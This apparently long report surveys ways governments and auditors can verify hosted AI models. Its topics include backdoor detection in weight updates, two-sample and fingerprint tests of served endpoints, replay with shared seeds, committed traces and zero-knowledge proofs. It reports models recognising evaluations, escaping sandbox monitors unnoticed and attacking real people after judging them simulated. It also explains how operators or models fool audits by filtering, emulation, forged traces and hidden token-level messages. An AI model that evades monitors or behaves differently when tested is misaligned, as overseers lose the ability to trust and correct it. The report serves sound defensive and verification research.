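The planted backdoor made a code-writing model send web requests to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test" when the prompt contained a secret phrase. A row on the page for one update with this backdoor showed that the new weights favoured "invalid" where the model was about to write "test". None of 22 harmless updates did this. The reviewer could see the backdoor's effect without knowing the secret phrase.

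The method flagged 40 of 47 updates with this backdoor and 7 of 320 clean ones. Even with these good rates, most alarms could be false if backdoors are rare. If 1% of a supplier's 10,000 updates contained a backdoor, the method would flag about 85 of the 100 bad updates and 217 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only 28% of flagged updates would have a backdoor. A regulator could use a flag to justify a closer inspection, but it would hardly be enough evidence for a fine.

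The method has other serious limits. It found none of the 48 backdoors in adapters, the hospital company's cheapest way to alter its model, and it never found a backdoor that changed only one character of the address. The main experiments also used a model with 270 million weights, about 1/260 the size of the hospital model. Here too, running the model worked better than reading its weights. Comparing the preferred tokens of the old and new versions on six example tasks revealed 46 of the 47 backdoors in full updates and 41 of the 48 in adapters.

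Bulut did not test an attacker who knew the method. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) tested one against a different audit, which looks for edits that remove a model's ability to refuse harmful requests. Training a model against the detector moved the model's score from above the alarm threshold to well below it. An attacker could also defeat the audit without training by supplying a false "original" for the comparison. A copy in escrow would prevent the substitution, provided the government obtained that copy independently, but it would not help if the hidden trait was already in the version the government approved.

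### When there is nothing to find

A real inspector doesn't know whether a model has a secret, so they can't just keep looking until one turns up, and models are prone to invent secrets. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) gave an AI auditor 50 answers from a model and asked it to describe the model's hidden trait or conclude that there was none. Under a prompt that forbade the model to deny having a goal, the auditor correctly concluded that an ordinary Llama model had no hidden trait in only 8% of trials. It usually reported a vague aim of maximising user engagement, which could describe almost any chatbot. Under two milder prompts, it reached the correct conclusion about the same model in about half of trials.

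An innocent operator would find it hard to rebut a false charge, and a guilty one could dismiss a correct finding as a mistake. Inspectors can reduce this problem by running the same audit on models they know to be clean, and by accepting a finding only if they can reproduce the suspected behaviour repeatedly.

Finding nothing is even weaker evidence. As *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains, Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone can plant a backdoor in any kind of model so that no feasible amount of querying will reveal it. Under the same kind of assumptions, they proved that in at least one simple kind of model, someone can plant a backdoor that even full access to the model will not reveal.

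### What governments have found in Chinese models

Chinese *open-weight* models provide a real test of inspection because anyone can download their weights. The US government's main evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. The evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. In April 2026, CAISI judged a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to be about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI and the British institute jointly assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot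 AI. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3 performed significantly below the most recent leading models on cyber tasks.

The choice of questions strongly affects what a test reveals. CAISI found an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A tester who wrote only in English would have missed most of the censorship, even though nobody had tried hard to hide it.

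These evaluations measure what a model can do and how it responds to the questions the testers thought of. They don't search for a secret loyalty and provide little evidence about whether one exists. A former State Department official, writing in Just Security, described American testing of Chinese models as "slow and sporadic". The official recalled that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated.

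In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies that use these models, including Airbnb and DoorDash. Finding 5 warns that the models' behaviour and security properties "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The auditing experiments support that warning, but the fact that tests could miss a backdoor is not evidence that a model has one.

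Recommendation B, "Know What Is Running", reflects the committees' concern that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They add that anyone can strip the safeguards from published weights with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A government test of the original model may therefore reveal little about the version a particular company uses.

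*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the report's 12 recommendations, including systematic evaluation of Chinese models, a standard for where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials", which is an inventory of the AI components in a product. An inventory would help an honest company find a model it had forgotten about, but a dishonest company could leave a model off the list. The report also proposes barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Like the FCC's decision on Chinese carriers, this would not rely on inspection.

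### Models that recognise a test

All behavioural evidence assumes that a model acts the same way in a test as it would in use. This assumption has become less reliable as models have got better at recognising tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96% of cases.

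Anthropic used tools that read a model's activations to look for cases where noticing a test changed what the model did. According to figures quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the tools linked awareness of a test to a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema rightly complains, Anthropic gives little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. An auditor with query-only access could not have obtained these percentages, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

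The reasoning that many models write before they answer used to give auditors an easier way to notice this, but it is becoming less informative. A Chinese news article on AISI's results, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at keeping a specified subject out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

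Judging a model only by its actions has also become harder. AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, restricted environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, with its safeguards switched off, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts. Earlier models did so in less than 15%. Mythos refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

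Bad behaviour in a test is still informative. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people uninvolved in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the setting is simulated.

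Good behaviour is weaker evidence. If the hospital model gives impartial advice on 500 invented patients, it may be impartial, or it may have detected that the patients were invented. An inspector who holds the weights can make the second explanation less likely by replaying real records, with the hospitals' permission, in the format the model normally receives. This would give the model few clues that it was being tested, but the inspector would still miss any trigger that appears in none of those records.

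## Testing a served model from the outside

An inspector who holds the approved weights can study them freely, but the doctors' answers come from the company's servers. The simplest way to compare the approved model with the one on the servers is to ask both the same questions. This needs no access to the servers themselves, so either a hospital or a government could do it if it had a trusted copy of the model.

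The auditor has to compare the pattern across many answers rather than match individual answers word for word. Models choose words partly at random, so the same model usually gives different answers when asked the same question twice.

### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

The standard statistical tool for comparing a served model with a trusted copy is a two-sample test. The auditor collects answers from both, using the same prompts and settings, then calculates how often a difference this large would arise by chance if both sets of answers came from the same distribution, meaning that each possible answer was as likely to come from one as from the other.

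Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. To measure how similar two answers to a prompt are, they lined the answers up and counted the positions where both had the same token. They then calculated:

distance = (average similarity of two trusted answers) + (average similarity of two service answers) − 2 × (average similarity of a trusted answer and a service answer)

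Suppose the prompt asks for a colour. The trusted copy answers "blue" 80% of the time and "red" 20%, while the service gives each answer half the time. Two trusted answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two service answers match with probability 0.5, and one answer from each matches with probability 0.5. The distance is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. If the service also answered "blue" 80% of the time, the distance would be 0.68 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.68 = 0.

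Two sets of answers from the same model differ a little by chance. To allow for this, the auditor repeatedly draws two sets of answers from the trusted copy and records the distance between them. If the distance between the service's answers and the trusted copy's is larger than 95% of these, the auditor flags the service, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on five open models, with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. Its median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4% against compressed versions and versions with a hidden watermark in their text. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time in an 8-billion-weight Llama model trained for one pass through 1,000 programming examples, even though the test prompts were passages from Wikipedia. That is encouraging for a government that wants to enforce a ban on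 undeclared fine-tuning, but nobody had trained that model to hide the change.

In the summer of 2024 the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints, run by nine companies, that offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that did not match the weights Meta had published. The answers from one company's version of a Llama model differed from those of the published version about as much as the answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. Each test cost less than a dollar, but the test can't identify the cause of a mismatch.

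In their audit of unofficial resellers, Zhang and colleagues measured the two-sample test's errors on endpoints they had set up themselves, three honest and three with a substituted model. The test wrongly flagged honest endpoints 4.67% of the time and missed 18.67% of the substitutions. One real reseller's version of Gemini-2.5-pro passed both this test on a set of competition mathematics problems and a separate fingerprint test, but its accuracy on the same problems was 40 percentage points below that of Google's own service.

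### Honest services also differ

Honest companies differ in how randomly they sample the model's output, how strongly they penalise repetition and whether they add a default system prompt. A test that compares a service with one reference setup will flag some of them for ordinary engineering decisions.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, recalibrated a version of the two-sample test to tolerate such differences. It then never caught a service that answered 10% of 200 requests with a different model. Their own method works as follows:

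1. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts and collects one answer to each.
2. The auditor runs the declared model over each answer and scores how much more surprising the words are than the model's own would be.
3. The auditor adjusts the model's temperature, the setting for how random its choices are, until the average score is zero. This removes differences that affect all the answers alike.
4. The auditor counts the answers that still look very surprising and compares the number with what the declared model produces under 16 to 19 honest configurations.

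The researchers tried this on 26 endpoints that appeared honest, serving two open models with 27 and 31 billion weights. For each endpoint, at most 6.9% of audits raised a false alarm. They also simulated services that sent 10% of requests to a cheaper or older model, and the method caught at least 69% of these services in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes of computing.

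In one of the remaining settings, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform and giving long answers. The method detected this substitution at most 7% of the time, even when the auditor sent 400 requests and the substitute answered a quarter of them.

Its results also depend on what the auditor counts as honest. The honest configurations included compressed weights, and three endpoints that served one of the models at 4 bits passed almost every audit. The hospital company could halve its chip bill by compressing its model and still pass. But an endpoint whose operator disclosed in its documentation that it added its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A government would have to decide in advance which changes break the agreement. If the company committed to one number format and one system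 prompt, the auditor could allow for fewer honest variations and set a stricter threshold.

### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Language models are bad at producing random answers, and their biases differ. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, Llama 3.3 favoured 53, and GPT-4o spread its answers over several numbers. A tester can use a table of these biases to fingerprint a model with little effort.

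Bruckner gave 165 models ten small tasks in four languages, such as naming a colour, a city or the result of a coin flip, and collected 40 sets of answers per model. The study took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.44. Bruckner compared the answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when one model gives each answer as often as the other does and 1 when the two have no answers in common. For a typical question, the divergence was 0.075 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.489 between the answers of two different models.

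Lowering the threshold for raising the alarm catches more substitutes but also accuses more honest services. Bruckner reports the error rate at the threshold where missed substitutes and false accusations are equally likely. That rate was 7.3% with all 40 sets of answers (600 queries, at 15 per set) and 10.6% with eight sets (about 120 queries).

These rates probably overstate how well the method works, because most of the substitutes were unrelated models. An operator trying to cut costs would more likely use a smaller or older relative of the declared model, which would tend to respond similarly. The auditor also needs a good reference, because ten of 34 pairs of companies serving the same model differed more than some pairs of different models do. Bruckner also had to leave out models that always reason before answering, since the method uses the model's immediate response.

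In one striking match, the fingerprint of a model that the company Writer markets as its own was as close to that of an open Qwen model as two samples from a single model usually are to each other. Bruckner presents such findings as statistical results, not accusations, and lists innocent causes of differences between services.

### A hidden mark in the reasoning summary

Some services hide a model's reasoning and show users a short summary instead. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to put a secret mark in these summaries. For each approved model, the auditor makes a secret list of about 30% of the vocabulary and trains an adapter that makes the listed words more common in the summaries. The auditor later counts the listed words in a published summary and checks whether the number is normal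 for the declared model. The operator has to install the adapter, so the method depends on some cooperation.

The auditor needs only one summary for each decision and doesn't have to send special questions. The main experiment tested seven substitutions among four open models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. With the threshold set to flag 1% of honest summaries, the method caught 99.9% of substitutions on mathematics, 97.5% on general reasoning and all of them on programming. In a mathematics test with 12 models and less training for each adapter, the detection rate fell to 81.9%. Translating the summaries into another language and back also weakened the mark, cutting detection in the four-model test to 79% on average and 57% in the worst case.

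A genuine mark is evidence that the approved model wrote the summary, but not that it wrote the answer above it. The hospital company could generate the two separately, using the approved model for the summary and a different model to recommend the dose.

### Three tiers of adversary

Bruckner sorts dishonest operators into three tiers. An *oblivious* operator switches models without looking at the incoming requests. A *filtering* operator recognises audit questions and sends those to the genuine model. An *emulating* operator makes its substitute imitate the genuine model's answers.

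Almost all the detection rates above come from trials with an oblivious operator. They are useful for estimating how well the tests would work if the hospital company is careless or only mildly greedy, but of little use if the company prepares for the tests.

Filtering is a serious problem for the one-word fingerprint. Doctors do not ask a medical system for random colours in Arabic, so the company could easily notice an account that did. Bruckner answers that an auditor can reword such questions endlessly, but the study did not test whether reworded questions produce the same fingerprint. The original two-sample test is also noticeable, because the auditor sends each prompt about ten times. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a test designed to avoid detectable query patterns for this reason, and Mei and colleagues' method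 likewise sends each ordinary prompt only once. The marked summaries are the hardest to filter, since the auditor can use ones that doctors have already received.

Bruckner argues that emulation is self-defeating, because a substitute that matched the genuine model on all everyday questions would cost about as much to build and run. That holds only if the operator cannot guess what the auditor will ask. Otherwise, the substitute only has to match the genuine model on the audit, which is a much smaller task. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites work in which researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to pass fingerprint audits. The marked summaries can also be forged. Zhang, Sun and colleagues trained substitutes to imitate published summaries without access to the secret word lists, and in the worst case the auditor accepted 63% of the forgeries.

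An operator directed by a hostile state may not fit any of these tiers. If it runs the approved model and alters only a handful of answers, it has no substitute model to disguise. The model would still answer 42 when asked for its favourite number, so a test that identifies models by such answers would still identify it as the approved one.

All of these operators benefit from returning only text. Some services also return the probability of each token, which gives an auditor far more information per query. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists withholding these probabilities among the ways a provider can frustrate an audit. A government could require the hospital company to return them, but software under the company's control would still produce them.

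### Why an audit should look like ordinary use

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of filtering. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and weakened them in normal driving, when the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

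The cars had passed laboratory tests for years, and repeating those tests would not have revealed the discrepancy. Researchers at West Virginia University found it by attaching portable instruments to the cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

An auditor could give the hospital company's model the equivalent of a road test by making the test requests look like ordinary ones. The auditor would write realistic patient records and send them through several hospitals' normal accounts, at the times and in the numbers that doctors do. An account registered to the government would be a poor choice, because the company could single it out for honest service without examining the questions. Realistic requests also help with the separate problem that the model itself may recognise a test.

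Better still, the hospitals could save a random sample of the answers their doctors receive, and the auditor could give the same records to the trusted copy. The company would then have no separate audit queries to recognise. But the auditor would see real patients' records, so the hospitals would need permission and a secure place to do the work.

### How many answers to check

If the company alters a share *p* of its answers and the auditor checks *n* answers at random, the chance of catching at least one altered answer is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 1% altered and 300 checks, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If the company alters one answer in a million, the auditor needs about 3 million checks for the same chance.

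These figures assume that the auditor recognises every altered answer. Zhang, Zhang and Qin give a formula that drops this assumption:

number of checks = ln(1 / chance of missing) ÷ (share altered × chance of recognising an altered answer)

The table shows the checks needed for a 95% chance of success.

| Share of answers altered | If the auditor recognises every altered answer | If the auditor recognises one in five |
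|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 149 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 15,000 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 15 million |

Sending 3 million queries is affordable, but a doctor who spent five minutes judging each answer would need 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work. An automatic checker would need a very low false alarm rate. If it wrongly flagged one unaltered answer in 1,000, it would raise about 3,000 false alarms while finding about three altered answers. To keep the risk of any false alarm in the whole audit to 5%, it could wrongly flag no more than one unaltered answer in 60 million.

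When the auditor cannot recognize any single altered answer and can only look for a shift in the average, the number of checks needed rises much faster, with the inverse square of the share of answers altered. If 200 checks are enough to detect a 10% share, a 1% share needs 20,000, and a share of one in a million needs 2 trillion.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin tested their approach by asking 17 commercial models for random numbers and strings, then mixing one model's answers into another's. With 80 queries and 30% of the answers replaced, they detected the mixture 85% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. They could also estimate the replaced share to within about four percentage points. These results cover 218 of the 272 possible pairs. The models in the other 54 pairs were too hard to tell apart, often because they were closely related.

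### The same model with different instructions

All these methods mainly test which model is answering, so they can miss changes to its instructions, such as the edits to the system prompt of xAI's Grok in February and May 2025. After the May edit, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X.

In July, Grok published antisemitic posts and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to the software around the model, which it said was independent of the model itself. The update was active for 16 hours and included instructions to match the tone of the posts Grok was replying to.

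A perfect test of identity would have passed Grok in May and July, because xAI had not swapped the model. A test that reacts to system prompts, as Mei and colleagues' does, might have detected a change, but it would not have shown whether the new instructions concerned politeness or politics. A brief audit at a random time each month would also have only about a 2% chance of falling within a 16-hour episode.

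Users spotted Grok's behaviour within hours because Grok was replying in public. The hospital system's answers are private, and a doctor who receives a slightly skewed recommendation has nothing to compare it with, so the auditor would have to test for the behaviour directly.

The auditor can adapt the two-sample test by recording one feature of each answer, such as whether it recommends a certain supplier's drug, instead of comparing every word. Suppose the trusted copy, running with the approved instructions, recommends that drug for 50% of a set of suitable patients, and the served system recommends it for 55%. With about 1,560 answers from each, the auditor has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at a 5% risk of a false alarm. This works even when every individual recommendation is medically defensible.

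The auditor has to think of the right feature and the right patients. If the company applied the same five-point bias to only 1% of the patients, the overall difference would shrink to 0.05 percentage points, and the auditor would need about 16 million answers from each system to have the same chance of finding it.

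## Checking that an answer came from the declared weights

An outside test can show at most that a service answers like the approved model. With the operator's help, a verifier can check that a particular answer came from the weights whose digest the operator published in advance. Zhang, Zhang and Qin note that such methods give strong guarantees but require the provider's cooperation. A government could make this cooperation a condition of a mitigation agreement.

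A verifier can check an answer with the least computation by rerunning the question on a trusted copy of the model. Other methods require more computation from the operator but don't require the verifier to have the whole model.

### Why honest reruns differ

A language model's calculations involve no randomness until the software picks a word. For that, the software uses random numbers from a generator that starts from a known number, the *seed*. Someone with the same weights, input, settings and seed should therefore get the same answer, word for word.

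Reruns often differ even when everyone is honest. As in training, chips add numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding. If a chip kept three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 would come to 100, because rounding removes each 0.4, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) would come to 101. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. In some models, other customers' requests can also affect which parts of the network process a word. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large model answered one question 1,000 times, always choosing its most probable word, and produced 80 different answers.

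A dishonest operator can hide behind this noise. If the hospital company's answer doesn't match the inspector's rerun, the company can blame rounding.

### Replay with a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, measures whether a mismatch is small enough for rounding to explain. It uses the way that most serving software picks a token. The model gives every possible token a score, the software adds a random number to each score, and the token with the highest total wins:

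total = score + temperature × random number

If the operator and the verifier use the same seed, they add the same random numbers, so an honest operator's choice can differ only through small errors in the scores. The verifier feeds the question and the finished answer into a trusted copy of the model. This takes a single pass, which is typically three to five times faster per token than writing the answer was. For each token, the verifier then calculates:

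margin = highest total on the trusted copy − total of the token the operator sent

Suppose the trusted copy's totals are 5.3 for "twice", 5.2 for "once" and 2.3 for "hourly". The margin is 0 if the company's answer uses "twice", 0.1 if it uses "once" and 3.0 if it uses "hourly". Rounding could easily explain a margin of 0.1 but would rarely produce one of 3.0. The verifier caps extreme margins, averages the rest over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

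Honest runs produced little noise. When the researchers ran Llama 3.1 8B on a different type of chip from the verifier's, about 99.9% of tokens had a margin of 0.12 or less. When they compressed the model to 4 bits, at least 1% of tokens had a margin above 1.

They tested the method on three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights. On the largest, 300 tokens, about the length of a short patient summary, were enough to distinguish a version compressed to 4 bits from the declared model almost perfectly. Detecting the compression with false alarms below 1% took about 1,000 tokens. Subtler shortcuts were harder to detect. Detecting that the model's working memory of the conversation was stored at 8 bits typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

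The method also detected faults in how the software picks tokens. It detected a wrong seed within a few hundred tokens. The researchers also simulated a bug that ignored the model's scores 1% of the time and instead picked at random from the top few candidates. When the bug chose between only the top two, averaging the margins did not reveal it on the 30-billion-weight model, but a statistic that counted only the largest margins did with 10,000 tokens.

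Much of the difficulty came from mixed hardware. A verifier that accepts several types of chip must tolerate more noise. Under those conditions, the average margin could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 on the 30-billion-weight model, even with 10,000 tokens. When the verifier used the same chip and software as the operator, a few thousand tokens were enough. The hospital company's agreement could therefore specify the chip and serving software, which would make the check more sensitive with few drawbacks.

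Sharing the seed also lets a verifier detect a compressed model whose temperature has been lowered to hide the compression. Without the seed, a verifier can still measure how improbable an answer is under the trusted copy, but the researchers fooled that test by compressing a model to 4 bits and lowering its temperature from 1.0 to 0.89, which brought the average improbability back to normal. Token-DiFR still caught the compressed model. The researchers did not test fine-tuned models, so these results give no detection rate for an undeclared adapter.

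### Replaying commercial services

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each company 2,000 prompts at temperature zero, which makes the software always pick the highest-scoring token, so no seed is needed. They collected about 500,000 tokens from each company and compared the average margins with those from their own full-precision and compressed copies of the model.

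Groq's answers were close to the full-precision model's, and SiliconFlow's resembled those of an 8-bit version, as each company advertised. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. The researchers found that Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat format with an older system prompt, which probably explained much of their difference. They did not explain Hyperbolic's result or accuse any company of serving a worse model.

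This experiment needed no cooperation from the operator, but an adversarial operator could defeat it by using the approved model for requests at temperature zero and a cheaper model for all others. To check answers generated at higher temperatures, the verifier has to know how the operator's software picks tokens and which random seed it used.

It also matters who chooses the seed. Suppose the approved model recommends one supplier's drug in half of its answers. If the hospital company could choose the seed, it could generate five answers and send one that recommended the drug. There is a 97% chance that at least one of the five would recommend it, and that answer would pass a replay perfectly. Karvonen and colleagues want services to let customers set the seed for each request, which would prevent this.

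### Exact replay and rare changes

Averaging over many tokens works well for detecting compression, which slightly disturbs the whole answer, but less well for detecting an operator that changes one word in one summary. In the honest Llama runs, about one token in 10,000 had a margin above 1.8. If the hospitals received 10,000 summaries a day, each 300 tokens long, roughly 300 tokens a day would exceed that margin by chance, and a deliberately altered drug name could be hidden among them.

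With exact replay, a server could not pass off cheating as rounding error, and a single wrong token in a checked answer would be evidence of a breach. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports reruns that match in every bit, without special routines that force the server to calculate in a fixed order. The method is intended for checking agreements between rival states, where each side will cheat if the monitoring leaves a gap. One such gap is secret communication, since a server can encode stolen data in its choices between almost equally good tokens, and an auditor who tolerates rounding errors will not notice. *Hawkeye* (2026) also pursues exact replay, by reproducing how Nvidia's chips round numbers and order their sums, details that are often undocumented.

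Exact and approximate replay both require the verifier to have the full weights and enough chips to run them. For the hospital company, the escrowed copy could serve as the reference.

### Checking activations instead of words

A verifier can reach a verdict from fewer tokens if the operator also sends evidence of the model's internal computation. In Karvonen and colleagues' second method, the operator reduces the thousands of activations behind a token to a few numbers and sends them with the answer. The verifier reruns the model and compares its own numbers with the operator's. This method detected 4-bit compression from two tokens.

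However, matching activations don't show that the model wrote the answer. The hospital company could write the summary by hand or with another model, then run the approved model over the finished text and send those activations, which would match the verifier's exactly. The researchers therefore recommend combining the two methods, so that the verifier checks the choice of words as well as the calculation behind them.

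### Committing to a record of the calculation

A *committed trace* is a record of a model's activations that the operator fixes before learning which parts the verifier will check. The verifier then examines a few entries instead of rerunning the whole model.

The operator builds a *Merkle tree* from the record. It hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the resulting digests in pairs until only one, the root, remains. Publishing the root commits the operator to every entry. To reveal one entry out of a million, the operator sends it with the 20 other digests needed to recompute the root. If the operator has changed the entry, the recomputed root will not match the published one.

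Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, published a protocol of this kind in March. It works as follows:

1. Before the service starts, someone trustworthy computes and publishes a root for the approved weights.
2. For each question, the operator runs the model, then sends the answer and a root for the trace.
3. The verifier sends a random number, which selects one value in the model's output and a random path from there back through every layer to the input.
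4. The operator reveals each value on the path, all the values that feed into it, and the weights that connect them.
5. The verifier recalculates each value on the path and rejects the answer if any of them is wrong.

The recalculation uses the basic formula of a neural network, *a* = φ(Σ *w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ), which multiplies each incoming value by its weight, adds the results, and applies a fixed function φ. If φ leaves positive numbers unchanged, and the incoming values 0.5 and 2 have weights 0.4 and 0.3, the next value should be 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. If the operator's trace contains 1.1 instead, the check fails.

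The verifier follows a whole path because related models behave almost identically in their early layers. The researchers compared Llama-2-7B with its fine-tuned chat version on 25 short texts. The average discrepancy grew from about 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last. A check at one random position could therefore easily land where the two models barely differ, but every path they tested revealed a difference. They also tried to forge traces by adjusting the activations step by step towards a false result. Across about 3.5 million paths, the smallest remaining discrepancy was 0.373.

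Committing to a trace of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds. zkLLM, which proves the entire calculation, took 388 seconds on the same computer. The trace evidence was larger, at about 3.4 megabytes against 183 kilobytes for zkLLM. Each check also reveals some of the weights, so a company that wants to keep its model secret could not let strangers run unlimited checks.

The protocol's formal guarantee covers only an operator that runs a noticeably different model and commits to that model's real trace. An operator that invents a trace can be harder to catch. If it confines the false step to one value in a layer of 4,096, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through that value. The verifier would need about 12,300 paths for a 95% chance of catching the change. At 3.4 megabytes per path, the evidence for one calculation could reach 42 gigabytes. Anchuri and colleagues leave security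 against such an operator as an open problem for language models.

They also describe a version for two competing servers, at least one of which must be honest. If the servers disagree, the verifier repeatedly halves the disputed part of the calculation to find the first step where they differ, then checks only that step. This needs few rounds even for a huge model, but someone independent has to run the second server.

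### A smaller record, and an operator with two models

*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, April 2026) describes a protocol that records much less. The operator passes the activations of one layer through a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that translates them into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The operator records the 32 strongest features for each token and publishes a Merkle root of these records with the answer. The verifier chooses which tokens to open only after the root is published. It then compares the revealed features with a library of 96 reference patterns from the genuine model and rejects the session if the average discrepancy exceeds a threshold.

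The extra work slowed the server by 18.5% when it handled one request at a time, but by at most 2.1% when it handled 32 together. Liu tested three genuine models with 1.7, 2 and 9 billion weights, and the method rejected every substitute. These included small models that Liu had trained to imitate the genuine model's features. The most successful imitation scored 2.78 times the threshold for rejection.

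The false-alarm rate is less certain. Liu set the threshold at the highest score among 112 honest runs, so none of those runs could exceed it. With a sample of that size, the true rate could be as high as 2.6%.

The protocol's main advantage over an earlier scheme, SVIP, is that the operator commits to a trace before the verifier requests evidence. Under SVIP, the verifier requests evidence after receiving the answer, so an operator can serve everyone from a model that is cheaper to run and use the declared model only when asked for evidence. Liu simulated 11 such operators. SVIP missed all of them, while the new protocol caught all 11 because each had already committed to a trace from the cheaper model.

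An operator can still cheat by running both models on every request, sending the doctor the substitute's answer and committing to the genuine model's trace. Liu's protocol does not detect this, but it does force the operator to run the genuine model. On Liu's server, cheating this way took 97% as long as honest service. A company that substitutes models to save money would therefore gain almost nothing, but a hostile state that wanted to alter medical advice could accept the expense.

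Liu also excludes sessions that carry no commitment and operators that retrain an entire model to match the published library. Nobody has tested the method on a model as large as the hospital's.

When the weights are secret, the verifier can instead recalculate parts of the trace inside protected hardware. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) takes this approach for fine-tuning and everyday use. Recording the trace less often saves work, but the verifier must then recalculate longer stretches, and rounding errors accumulate. Liu reports that the system's overhead is 14% to 83%.

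### Proving the whole calculation

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that every step of a calculation was done correctly, without revealing anything about its secret inputs. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses one to prove that the operator has weights matching the published commitment, and that running the declared model with those weights on the given input produces the claimed output.

To build such a proof, the operator translates the calculation into equations, each of which holds only if one small step, such as a multiplication, is correct. The operator then combines the values into polynomials, so that the verifier can test all the equations together at a random point. If a step is wrong, two polynomials that should be identical will differ. Two different polynomials of degree one million agree at no more than a million points, and the verifier picks from about 2²⁵⁵ points, so a false calculation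 has practically no chance of passing.

Functions such as exponentials are hard to express in these equations. NanoZK replaces them with tables of 65,536 precalculated values and proves that the operator looked up the right entry. In tests on three small models, using the tables changed how well the models predicted text by less than 0.01%.

The weights stay secret because the operator hides every value it commits to behind a random number. For a list of activations *h*₁ to *h*ₙ, the commitment is:

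*B* = *h*₁*G*₁ + *h*₂*G*₂ + … + *h*ₙ*G*ₙ + *rU*

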